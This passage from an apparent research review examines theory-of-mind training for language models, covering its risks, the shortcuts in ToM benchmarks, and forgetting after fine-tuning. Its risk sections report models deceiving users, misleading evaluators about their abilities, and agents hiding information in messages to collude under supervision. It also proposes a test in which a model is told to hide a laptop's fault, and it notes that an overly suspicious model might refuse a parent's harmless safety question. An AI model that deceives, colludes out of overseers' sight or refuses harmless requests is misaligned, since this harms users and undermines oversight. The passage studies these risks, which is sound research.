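Deeper modelling can also harm the agent that does it. Earlier theoretical work had predicted an arms race in which deception drives agents to model each other ever more deeply. Alon found that agents with high levels of theory of mind were good at seeing through bluffs but also read intentions into random or harmless behaviour, which the summary compares to paranoia.

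The proposed safeguard, the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), is for an agent whose opponent models others more deeply than the agent can. The agent checks whether the opponent's behaviour still fits its predictions. If it doesn't, the agent stops relying on its model and switches to a fixed policy. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it plays to limit its worst possible loss. In a mixed-motive game, it uses a "grim trigger", cooperating until the other side breaks trust and then never again. A more sophisticated opponent can foresee this response, so it has a reason not to deceive. In Alon's simulations, the safeguard reduced deception and left the protected agent better off.

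This is the clearest demonstration that deeper modelling can produce manipulation by itself, once an agent has a goal that manipulation serves. But the agents are small programs in games with known pay-offs, whereas a language model fine-tuned on stories has no explicit nesting level or fixed pay-off. The safeguard would also be hard to copy. A person talking to a chatbot can do something similar by checking a price list or asking someone else, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

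### What could go wrong with users and between agents

Nguyen's survey lists the harms that better theory of mind might make worse. Three affect users directly, and three arise when several AI agents interact.

| Risk | What better theory of mind might add | Evidence that Nguyen cites |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and social engineering | Inferring beliefs and preferences from casual conversation, then using them in personalised scams | Models inferred writers' age, gender, education and social status, even from anonymised text |
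| Deception | More targeted fraud and misinformation, and models that mislead their developers | Models deceived users under pressure and misled evaluators about their own abilities |
| Unintended anthropomorphism | Unwarranted trust and emotional attachment | Street's argument and research on manipulative chatbot design |
| Exploitation of other agents | Coaxing another agent into leaking data or misbehaving | Some models were easy to exploit in a variant of the board game Diplomacy |
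| Escalation of conflict | Greater skill at fighting or outmanoeuvring opponents | Models escalated unpredictably in simulated war games, sometimes to nuclear strikes |
| Collective misalignment | Secret cooperation between agents | Agents hid information in their messages in order to collude under supervision |

Some of the most concrete evidence is for the privacy risk. In one study that Nguyen describes, researchers trained simple classifiers to infer a user's characteristics from a model's internal activations. The classifiers were about 80% accurate on average in real conversations, and became more accurate as the conversations went on. A model that infers this much about a person's background without special training might also learn to infer their worries and mistaken beliefs, which are more useful to a scammer.

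However, this evidence mostly shows that the harms are possible. To show that theory of mind makes them worse, a study would have to compare models that differ in theory of mind and little else. Guessing someone's age from their writing doesn't require attributing a belief to them, and two agents could share a secret code without modelling each other in any depth. The list is most useful as a guide to what developers should test after training.

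Nguyen also suggests ways to keep the useful abilities while reducing the risks. One is unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge or skills. Others are adjusting the model's activations directly and training it to behave well even when someone disturbs them. Unlearning has no obvious target here, because a model that could no longer represent false beliefs would be worse at lying but also unable to explain `sorted` to a user who misunderstands it.

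### Favouring the skills that help cooperation

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, starts from the same problem and asks which related skills are safer to develop. Ward accepts much of the supporters' case, but thinks it was never in doubt that advanced AI systems would understand human values. Understanding those values better does not settle what the systems will do with that understanding. Even the ability to care about what others want is risky, because wanting others to be worse off requires the same ability.

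Ward also describes how ordinary training could give a model an incentive to manipulate people, which the argument from Wimmer and Perner doesn't cover. Methods that train models on human preferences usually assume that those preferences stay the same, but talking to a model can change what a person wants. Research that Ward cites finds that training under this assumption can implicitly reward a model for changing people's preferences in undesirable ways. A model with better theory of mind would presumably be better at finding ways to do this.

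Ward's answer is "differential progress", which means advancing skills that reliably make people better off ahead of those that are dangerously dual-use. The examples are trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. In the sale of a used laptop with a failing battery, a seller that models the buyer well can correct the buyer's false belief about the battery or exploit it. A mediator that both sides trust could inspect the laptop, a reputation system would make a lie hurt the seller's later sales, and a tamper-proof battery report would let an honest seller prove its claim. All three help honest sellers more than dishonest ones.

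The principle is appealing, but it is harder to apply to training data than to laptops. A false-belief story teaches a model the same inference whether it later corrects people or cheats them. Hwang and colleagues' conversation training came closer to what Ward has in mind, though even that wasn't purely cooperative.

Developers may have more control over where they add the ability. Zhou and colleagues built a separate user-modelling agent, which developers can add to a coding assistant but leave out of a sales chatbot. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model itself, so the change is present in every application that uses that model.

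### What this view predicts

Suppose a developer trains a language model on mental states, keeps a matched control, and instructs both to sell the laptop without revealing the fault. If the cautious view is right, the trained model should succeed more often. The studies of children suggest its advantage will be largest in long conversations with a suspicious buyer, where the seller has to remember what the buyer has heard and worked out. The advantage should be small when a single false sentence is enough. Weaker models should gain more than strong ones, unless training teaches strong models to use the buyer's beliefs where they previously only reported them.

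The prediction is less definite when the model isn't instructed to deceive. The argument doesn't imply that a model will lie more when it gains nothing by lying. The danger would come if the developer then used RL to reward sales or user approval, because a model that understands users better may sooner find a deception that increases its reward.

Alon's results suggest also checking for excessive suspicion. A trained model might read a bad motive into an innocent request and, for example, refuse to tell a worried parent which household chemicals are poisonous.

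All these predictions depend on the training really improving a model's theory of mind. If it only teaches the model to recognise how benchmark stories are built, the trained model should sell no more laptops than the control.

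## The case that current training teaches benchmark patterns

Sceptics doubt that the training changes a model's theory of mind much. If the right answer in a collection of stories is usually the first container mentioned, a model can score well by learning to name that container, without considering what any character believes. Learning this shortcut won't help the model explain `sorted` to a user or persuade someone to buy a faulty laptop.

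The best evidence for this view comes from researchers who trained a model on one set of stories and tested it on another.

### Seven training mixes

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 examples from each dataset. They trained seven models, one for every combination of the three datasets. They tested all seven on new questions from the same datasets and on two tests that none had trained on. One was OpenToM, and the other used FANToM's conversations but asked for a list of characters, such as everyone who knows a certain fact, whereas the training questions offered two possible answers.

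| Trained on | Hi-ToM (%) | FANToM (%) | ExploreToM (%) | OpenToM (%) | FANToM lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

All seven models improved a lot on the datasets they were trained on and hardly at all on others. Their OpenToM scores stayed between 56.9% and 61.8%, and were no higher after training on three datasets than after training on one. Scores on the training datasets kept rising over ten passes through the data while the other scores stayed flat, so longer training probably wouldn't have helped.

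The model trained on FANToM got 91.5% of the two-choice questions right, but its score on the list questions was slightly lower than before training. The list result is especially informative because the conversations were of the same kind. If a model has worked out who knows what, it should be able to list those people.

Some scores on other datasets fell. Training on ExploreToM lowered the FANToM score from 27% to 14.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was already making a systematic mistake before training, and training seems to have made it do so more consistently. Each row of the table describes a single trained model, so differences of a few points may be noise, but this drop is probably too large to be noise.

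### When harder questions become easier

Sarangi and Salam also trained models on Hi-ToM questions of particular orders. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B did much worse on third- and fourth-order questions than on first-order ones, as a person would, but training could reverse this pattern.

| Trained on | First order (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Fourth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
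| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never trained on. This is hard to reconcile with real belief reasoning, because anyone who can work out what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks should find it easier to work out what Oliver thinks. The model trained only on fourth-order questions even became much worse at first-order ones. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models exploited some regularity in Hi-ToM's templates that is more useful at higher orders, but they don't identify it.

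Zhong and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained on Hi-ToM. Checking the questions by hand, they found a rule that helps explain it. Under this rule, the answer to a question about nested beliefs is where the object was when the outermost character, the first one named in the question, left. The rule correctly answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

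Oh and colleagues reproduce a Hi-ToM story that shows how it works. Jackson, Charlotte, Avery, Liam and Benjamin are in a cellar, and some corn is in a blue treasure chest. Jackson leaves. Charlotte moves the corn to a green crate and leaves. Avery, Liam and Benjamin then leave one after another without touching the corn. The question is where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is.

Benjamin saw the move, so he thinks the corn is in the crate. But Jackson left before the move, so Jackson thinks it is still in the chest and assumes Benjamin does too, which makes the chest the right answer. The rule gives the same answer in one step, without any information about Benjamin, because the corn was in the chest when Jackson left. If the question asked where Jackson thinks Liam thinks Avery thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is, the rule would still take one step and still be right.

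The rule fails if we reverse the question and ask where Benjamin thinks Jackson thinks the corn is. The corn was in the crate when Benjamin left, so the rule gives the crate. But Benjamin watched Jackson leave before the move, so the right answer is the chest. A rule with this flaw can reach 95% only if few Hi-ToM questions expose it.

An even cruder habit, always giving the object's starting place, would produce the reversed difficulty. When everyone starts in the same room and nobody talks afterwards, the right answer is always where the object was when the first of the named characters left. Suppose five characters leave one by one. The first doesn't touch the object, and each of the others moves it somewhere new before leaving. The starting place is then the right answer whenever the question names the first person to leave. If questions name characters at random, a model with this habit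 scores 20% on first-order questions, 40% on second-order, 60% on third-order and 80% on fourth-order.

The model trained only on fourth-order questions showed a similar climb, scoring 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%. This shows how adding characters to a question can make it easier for a model that isn't tracking the characters' beliefs, though it doesn't prove that this model had learned this habit.

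The models' written reasoning is another reason to suspect that they learned benchmark patterns. On the corn question, the 14-billion-parameter model of Oh and colleagues gave the right answer but justified it partly by stating that Benjamin never entered the cellar. Their smallest model wrote that if a character called Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket, and then correctly answered that Noah would look for a sweater in the bucket.

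### Looking for shortcuts in eight datasets

Zhong and colleagues then audited eight theory-of-mind datasets. For each one, they showed a language model a small, balanced sample of questions with their answers and asked it to propose rules that might give the right answers without reasoning about minds. They turned each proposed rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the dataset. A dataset failed if any program scored at least 20 percentage points higher than both random guessing and always giving the most common answer.

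They also checked for giveaways in the wording, such as right answers that tend to be longer than wrong ones. For a surface feature Z and the correctness Y of an answer, they calculated

$$S = \frac{I(Z;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, and I(Z;Y), the mutual information, is how much knowing the feature Z reduces that uncertainty. The score ranges from 0, when Z doesn't help predict whether the answer is correct, to 1, when Z fully determines it. A dataset failed if its average score over several features was 0.15 or more.

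Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi failed at least one of the checks. These rules work for the last three:

- In ExploreToM, if the question asks about a room, name the only room in the story or the most prominent one. Otherwise, name the last container mentioned. Together these get 87% of the dataset right.
- In FANToM, if the question asks whether someone knows something, answer "yes" when their name appears in the short version of the conversation. This is right 85% of the time. On two-choice factual questions, reject any option saying that the text "does not provide" the information, which always works.
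- In ToMi, give the final container if the question contains "really" or "now", and the first container if it asks about the beginning. These two rules get 75% of the dataset right.

The ToMi result is less damning than the others, because naming the final container is correct when a question asks where an object really is. The result mostly shows that many ToMi questions aren't about beliefs, so a high overall score is weak evidence of belief reasoning.

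OpenToM and ToMATO passed the audit, as did two datasets that combine text with video. All three training datasets in Sarangi and Salam's experiment failed it, so their models may have failed to generalise because the stories offered an easier way to earn the reward.

### How a habit from one dataset can hurt on another

Zhong and colleagues trained models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM to see how shortcuts affect training. They used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning without it. All three methods raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ExploreToM score from 62.0% to between 94% and 96%, but lowered its Hi-ToM score from 43.6% to between 34.0% and 35.3%. The drop is negative transfer, since both datasets test the same ability.

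A model with 3 billion parameters did about as well on ExploreToM as the larger one and also got worse on Hi-ToM, but the larger model did clearly better on OpenToM. We would expect this if ExploreToM mainly taught simple rules, which a small model can learn as easily as a large one. When language models graded the written reasoning for logical consistency, its score fell from 4.5 out of 10 before training on ExploreToM to 1.0 afterwards.

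These shortcuts may explain the negative transfer. Naming the last container mentioned often works in ExploreToM, but in the corn story it gives the wrong answer, the green crate. Deeply nested Hi-ToM questions often have an early location as their answer, so this shortcut should hurt accuracy most there. Sarangi and Salam's results fit this explanation. After training on ExploreToM, their model lost 6.6 points on first-order Hi-ToM questions and 11.7 points on fourth-order ones.

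A model with such a habit is no better at understanding or deceiving users. It might be slightly worse at both if it carried the habit into real conversations.

### What happens with better data

The sceptical argument is much weaker for training on data without obvious shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM, which had passed their audit. The model scored 46.4% before this training and 83.1% after SFT. It scored 89.1% after RL with written reasoning and 78.7% after RL without it, so the reasoning seems to help.

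They then tested the OpenToM models on other datasets.

| Model | ToMATO (%) | ExploreToM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| SFT on OpenToM | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| RL with reasoning on OpenToM | 70.4 | 71.0 |

RL with reasoning improved both scores. The larger gain, on ExploreToM, is harder to interpret because that dataset has shortcuts, and a new habit the model picked up might happen to work there. The gain on ToMATO is less open to this objection, but it is only 2.9 points.

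RL also improved accuracy on more deeply nested questions. A model trained with RL on only first-order OpenToM questions scored 74.3% on second-order ones, compared with 45.7% before training and 65.3% after SFT. Unlike the Hi-ToM models, it still scored lower on second-order questions than on first-order ones, where it reached 95.0%.

In another test, the researchers changed a few words in each story so that the right answer flipped, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". The RL model's score fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, and the SFT model's from 83.1% to 66.0%. The RL model must therefore have answered both versions correctly for at least 89.1 + 81.2 − 100 = 70.3% of the stories. That is at least 79% (70.3 / 89.1) of the stories whose original version it got right. The same calculation gives at least 59% for the SFT model. So the RL model was usually responding to the detail that determines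 the answer.

These results don't show that clean data is enough. The SFT model was trained on the same OpenToM stories, yet its ToMATO score fell by more than ten points, so it must have learned something specific to OpenToM. The audit catches only rules that a language model generates and that beat the baseline by a wide margin, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some. They used a learning rate twenty times higher for RL than for SFT, which may explain part of the difference between the two, but not why RL improved on the untrained model.

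*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) suggests that keeping a full record of beliefs helps a model more than noting only what changed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to restate each line of a story and then list where things were and what everyone believed answered 86.6% of the questions correctly. Models that described only what had changed at each step reached 43.8%, though their reasoning was roughly as long. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't require a full record of beliefs, which takes more work than naming a container.

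### Other data and larger models

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 questions they wrote to defeat shortcuts. They used RL that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer. The larger model's Hi-ToM score rose from 55.0% to 70.8%. The smaller model's score rose from 56.2% to 65.8% with this reward, but fell to 52.8% when they rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

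The larger model's score on SimpleToM, the test with Mary and the mouldy Pringles, rose from 61.8% to 96.8%, so the training may have helped it use its inferences about people's beliefs. However, a model that had only learned to assume ignorance would also score well, because SimpleToM's stories depend on someone not knowing something.

BigToM, a collection of stories about what people see, believe and do, offers a stricter test. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two versions of each BigToM story, one in which the character learns about a change and one in which the character doesn't, and gave credit only if the model got both right. A model that always assumed ignorance would score zero. For training, they generated conversations between simulated users and an assistant that could see each user's beliefs, goals and emotions. They then fine-tuned other models on the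 assistant's replies and on questions about the users, without showing those models the hidden information.

Scores on the belief questions rose from 31.0% to 44.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.5% to 43.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo-3-7B lost 8.2 points, even though it had become better at following users' preferences. So SFT can also teach something that transfers to belief stories, but this depends on the model.

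*ZenGen* (2026) reports training somewhat larger models, with 27 and 32 billion parameters, in stages that combine SFT and RL. Its data pipeline checks whether a model can still answer an item when the story, the question or the answer options are removed. Items that the model can answer without the story are sent back for repair. Both trained models scored higher on average than the models they started from across five tests of social understanding. But some of the training items imitated the format of existing benchmarks, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tests.

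Large models can have this problem too. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li et al., 2026) tested large models without special theory-of-mind training. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 54.9% on Hi-ToM with multiple-choice options and 69.1% without them. When given options, it often looked for reasons to pick one instead of working through the story. Today's leading models are much stronger, but developers who fine-tune them on multiple-choice questions could still reward picking answers this way.

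### Why success would remove the reassurance

If training teaches only shortcuts, developers have little reason to worry that it will make models better at manipulation, but they also get nothing useful from it. Any developer who wants models that understand users therefore has a reason to fix the data, and checking for shortcuts takes fairly little effort. As the data improves, experiments in which the training failed become weaker evidence that it won't make models better at manipulation.

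This also applies to some of the evidence that false-belief training doesn't help users. Gong, Chen and colleagues found no reliable improvement in coding or emotional support, but they trained their models on ExploreToM. Their result may reflect the limits of that dataset more than the limits of mental-state training.

Better transfer between benchmarks doesn't show that a model can persuade or deceive anyone. A model might learn to track beliefs in many kinds of stories and still fail to use a buyer's beliefs when trying to sell a laptop. But once training improves a model on clean datasets it has never seen, the developer can no longer assume it will fail and needs to directly test its ability to persuade and deceive.

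## What mental-state training costs in other abilities

Mental-state training can damage a model's other abilities, even if it teaches the model nothing about minds, because it changes parameters the model also uses for arithmetic, code and conversation. Training on ExploreToM stories lowered scores on Hi-ToM stories. Two groups tested for damage outside belief stories, one with school mathematics and the other with questions about everyday social situations.

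### Mathematics before and after

After training five Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 belief questions, Lu and colleagues tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school math word problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brought the scores close to zero, though Lu and colleagues give exact figures only for reinforcement learning (RL).

| Model | Before (%) | After RL (%) | Change (points) | Fewer problems solved |
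|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 47.99 | 45.49 | −2.50 | 33 |
| 1.5B | 70.28 | 67.48 | −2.80 | 37 |
| 3B | 86.73 | 86.20 | −0.53 | 7 |
| 7B | 92.04 | 91.58 | −0.46 | 6 |
| 7B-1M | 91.13 | 90.83 | −0.30 | 4 |

(The 7B-1M model is a version of the 7B model that can read texts of up to a million tokens.)

The falls after RL are small enough that some of them could be chance. If a model can solve a share p of all such problems, its score on a random sample of n problems has a standard error of

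$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 7B model, the standard error of a score is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1319), or about 0.75 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a fall of 0.46 points is well within sampling error. For the 1.5B model, the fall of 2.8 points is roughly one and a half times the standard error of the difference, which is about 1.8 points.

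This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different problems, but each model answered the same problems before and after training, so only the problems where its result changed matter. If d of the n results changed, in either direction, the standard error is about √d/n. If 250 of the 1.5B model's 1,319 results changed, the standard error would be √250/1319, or 1.2 points, and a fall of 2.8 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Lu and colleagues don't report how many results changed.

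All five models scored lower after training, which also suggests a real decline. If each had been as likely to rise as to fall, all five would fall one time in 32. But the models answered the same problems and trained on the same stories, so they aren't five independent tests. The comparison may also slightly favor the original models, because the researchers picked a prompt that gave those models their best scores. The training probably did make the two smallest models slightly worse, with little or no harm to the others.

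Scores also vary by chance from one training run to another, and this variation can be larger than that from the choice of problems. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. They trained one of them three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some starting values. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. Lu and colleagues used different models and a different training method, so the spread may differ for theirs, but a half-point change in a single training run is too small to interpret.

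### Why the collapse after SFT is hard to interpret

The fall from 92% to nearly zero is too large to be sampling error, but its cause is unclear because the SFT and RL runs differed in more than the training method.

The SFT models were trained on answers with no working shown. To solve the baker's problem, a model has to multiply 4 by 12 to get 48, then subtract 31 to get 17. It can take these steps one at a time if it writes out its working, but a model that has learned to reply in a word or two has to do them all before it produces its first token. Many GSM8K problems need more steps than this one. The maths prompt also asked for the final answer inside a box, so if the scoring program checked only the box, a bare "17" would have counted as wrong.

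The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was also twenty times higher for SFT (0.00001 against 0.0000005). SFT didn't necessarily move the parameters further overall, because it used batches of 256 questions and so made only about 13 updates per pass through the data, whereas RL made 400. To find out which difference mattered, a researcher would have to train one model with SFT on full written reasoning and another with SFT on bare answers at a lower learning rate.

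Lu and colleagues also had no matched control, but experiments on unrelated data partly fill this gap. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several narrow tasks and tested it on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. The original model scored 39.3. It scored 3.6 after learning to label clauses in contracts and 0.0 after learning to sort voice-assistant commands into seven types. On HumanEval, a programming test, its score fell from 56.1 to 22.0 after the contract task and to 1.8 after the voice-command task.

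Training the same model on a third task, DROP, did much less harm, lowering its MATH score only to 33.4. DROP is a set of reading-comprehension questions that often require counting or arithmetic. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, each of the three tasks lowered the MATH score from 19.9 to zero. So SFT on short answers can reduce a mathematics score to zero even when the training data has no mental-state content, and the size of the drop depends on both the task and the model.

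SFT on belief stories doesn't always cause a collapse either. Gong, Chen and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM stories, and the model remained almost as accurate as before in conversations that included mathematics problems. The near-zero scores are therefore best seen as a warning about one way of doing SFT, and developers can probably avoid most of the loss.

### Shorter reasoning in small models

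RL preserved the mathematics scores but changed how the smaller models reasoned. After RL, the 1.5B model's responses to Hi-ToM questions were 88.4% shorter on average, while its accuracy rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. In one sample answer, the 0.5B model wrote no reasoning and instead copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions, then named a container. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and saw it in the models with up to 3 billion parameters.

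This outcome is unsurprising because the reward didn't check the reasoning. A small model that reasons badly may do better by skipping the reasoning and relying on a pattern in the stories.

Larger models kept their reasoning and improved it. GPT-4.1 graded the reasoning from 0 to 1 for logic and faithfulness to the story, and the 7B-1M model's grade rose from 0.515 to 0.717. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini answer the same questions with the 7B-1M model's reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, and was still 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence, which often contained the answer. Reasoning from the 3B model helped less (76.2% and 55.8%), although its grade had also risen, from 0.423 to 0.598. "Collapse" therefore describes the two smallest models better than the 3B one.

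Losing written reasoning is a drawback even when the answers are right, because users and developers read it to check how a model reached its answer. The small models seem to have lost it mostly on belief questions. If the 1.5B model had cut its mathematical working by 88%, it would surely have lost far more than 2.8 points on the mathematics test. The prompt for that test asked the model to think step by step, and it evidently still could.

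### Worse scores on another social test

In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) used tests much closer to the training data. They trained Llama-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning on 7,000 extra questions made the same way as those in the ToMATO benchmark. They then tested it on that benchmark and on SocialIQa, a multiple-choice test of common sense about everyday social situations.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
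|---|---|---|
| ToMATO, scenarios from the same sources as the training data | 50.3 | 74.6 |
| ToMATO, scenarios from other sources | 44.8 | 67.9 |
| SocialIQa | 63.9 | 46.7 |

After training on ToMATO, the model lost 17.2 points on SocialIQa, a test of the social understanding that the training was supposed to strengthen. SocialIQa has three options per question, so guessing would score about 33%, and the loss was more than half of the model's margin over guessing. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to ToMATO.

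However, the two versions took the tests in different ways. The original model saw the answer options and replied with a letter. The fine-tuned model saw only the conversation and the question, and the researchers counted whichever option it considered the most probable continuation. (They left the options out because including them had made the results worse.)

The probability a model gives an answer depends on the answer's wording as well as on whether it is right. ToMATO's answers are long sentences of one type, such as "He thinks that he feels a mix of concern and annoyance". After training on thousands of these, a model may give odd probabilities to SocialIQa's shorter answers, however well it understands the situation. Some of the ToMATO scenarios from other sources were based on SocialIQa, and the model's average score on that group rose by 23 points. The model may therefore have understood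 the situations in SocialIQa but failed because of the style of the answers.

Because the original model was not also scored by probability, it is unclear how much the testing method contributed to the fall in SocialIQa scores. The fall is good evidence that this model became less useful for other social questions in this set-up, but weak evidence that it understood people less well.

### Lost knowledge or a changed habit

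In both experiments, a low score could mean that the model had lost an ability or that it had changed how it answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how easily a change in how a model answers can be mistaken for a lost ability. After they fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, the average score on a set of commonsense questions fell by 3.0 points. All twelve fine-tuned versions scored lower, which looked like a clear case of forgetting.

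They then asked the same 300 questions but told the models to reply with only a letter. This time the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the originals. With 300 questions, a gain of that size could easily be chance, but the consistent loss had disappeared. The models still had the knowledge and had only failed to show it when they answered at length.

The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 83.3% on mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original, but formatting may explain much of the gap. The prompts asked for the final answer on a separate line in a fixed form, and the fine-tuned model left this line out of about a quarter of its answers across all subjects. Counting only the mathematics answers that included the line, the fine-tuned and original models scored 95.8% and 96.0% respectively, which reduces the gap from 9.6 points to 0.2. Formatting may explain less of the gap than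 this suggests, because a model might leave the line out more often on problems it can't solve. But the omission was fairly easy to correct, since further training with RL cut the missing lines from 24% of answers to 2.5%, while training with random rewards didn't.

The right control depends on the task. On logic questions, telling an original model to reply with only a letter lowered its accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Asking for only the answer is a fair test of knowledge that a model can recall in one step, but a poor test of problems it has to work through. For GSM8K, the control must instead get the fine-tuned model to write more.

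### A test that would separate them

A researcher could settle the question for belief training by giving the trained model and the original the baker's problem and a thousand others like it. Each model would answer every problem twice, once by continuing from a first line of working that the researcher supplies ("First, find the number of rolls baked:") and once by replying with just a number. The scorer, whether a person or a program, should count a right answer wherever it appears in the reply.

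| Condition | If only the answering habit changed | If the ability is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | trained model scores near zero | trained model scores near zero |
| First line of working supplied | trained model scores close to the original | trained model still scores far below the original |
| Number only | original falls to about the trained model's score | original stays well above the trained model |

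Supplying the working could also recover only part of the loss, say half. A matched control, trained for example on one-word answers about the colours of objects, would then show how much of the remaining loss was due to training on beliefs.

The experiments with HyperRepair suggest that much of the ability survives even when the score collapses completely. Tang, Wang and colleagues took the Qwen model whose MATH score had fallen to 0.0, left its fine-tuned weights unchanged, and attached a small network with about 0.13% as many parameters as the model. This raised the score to 35.8. A network that small can hardly contain the mathematics by itself, but part of the gain may be new learning, since repaired models beat the original on several multiple-choice tests. Programming recovered less fully, with HumanEval at 36.0 compared with the original 56.1.

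A changed habit still matters to users. Someone who asks how many rolls are left and gets a wrong number doesn't care whether the model could have found the right one with a different prompt. But the distinction helps developers choose a fix, because a few worked examples may correct a habit, while a lost ability has to be taught again.

### Why fine-tuning causes forgetting

The SFT loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the target answers to the training questions. A parameter change that makes the target answer "basket" more probable lowers this loss by the same amount whether or not it also ruins long division. Whether the model keeps an old ability therefore depends on which of the many possible solutions training happens to find.

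Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model will forget. They fine-tuned dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B with different settings on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but consistently fell with SFT, even when both methods reached the same level on the new task.

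The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on the new task, which measures how far the model's answers had drifted. A simple curve based on this drift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition network, where the researchers could measure everything more precisely. The size of the weight changes did not predict forgetting consistently.

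An invented example with the Sally question shows why SFT on bare answers can cause a lot of drift. Suppose the original model gives the right answer with some explanation 50% of the time, the bare word "basket" 2% of the time and a wrong answer 48% of the time. One way to get a perfect score is to drop the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their old proportions. The divergence of this model from the original is ln(1/0.52), or about 0.65. Another way is always to reply "basket", which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.02), or about 3.91. Both models are right every time, but the second has moved six times as far. (Shenfeld and colleagues average over the original model's answers, whereas this calculation averages over the new model's. The numbers differ, but the two models rank the same way.)

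RL tends to keep the model close to the original because it works with answers the model already gives. SFT trains the model to match target answers, which may leave it close to the original or move it very far away.

The researchers tested this explanation directly with the image network. It had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network already produced, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. In another experiment, a model trained by SFT on an RL model's outputs retained as much as the RL model. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the outputs a model learns to produce than on the training algorithm.

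The KL penalty in RL directly limits drift only on the belief questions. But according to these results, drift on the new task predicts losses elsewhere well, so the penalty may protect arithmetic better than one would expect. It may also be unnecessary, since Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their RL runs and those models forgot little.

### Training in a way that preserves old abilities

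Developers who prefer SFT can train on answers closer to what the model would write anyway. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that SFT causes much less forgetting when the model generates fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers generated only once, by the original model, are not enough. For belief training, a developer could have the model answer questions about each story several times with its own reasoning, keep the correct answers, train on them and repeat.

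*Retaining by Doing* also identifies an exception, in which the original model's answers form a single cluster and SFT can cause less forgetting than RL. RL has the advantage when the answers form several clusters, such as short answers and long explanations, which is probably the normal situation for a language model.

A lower learning rate helps too, but it makes training slower. In experiments by Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, lower rates reduced forgetting up to a point, beyond which the model needed proportionally more steps and retained no more. Their main remedy is self-generated replay. Before the fine-tuning, the original model writes a large number of texts with no prompt except the marker that opens a document. The fine-tuning then minimises

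$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, L_replay is the KL divergence from the original model on the texts it wrote, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The penalty in RL compares the two models on belief stories, while this one compares them on recipes, news, program code and whatever else the original model produces.

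The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tested it on science and general knowledge. Replay almost eliminated the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning caused. Text from another developer's training data worked just as well, as long as the model was trained only to keep its predictions on that text unchanged. When it was trained to reproduce the text, it forgot more than it did without replay.

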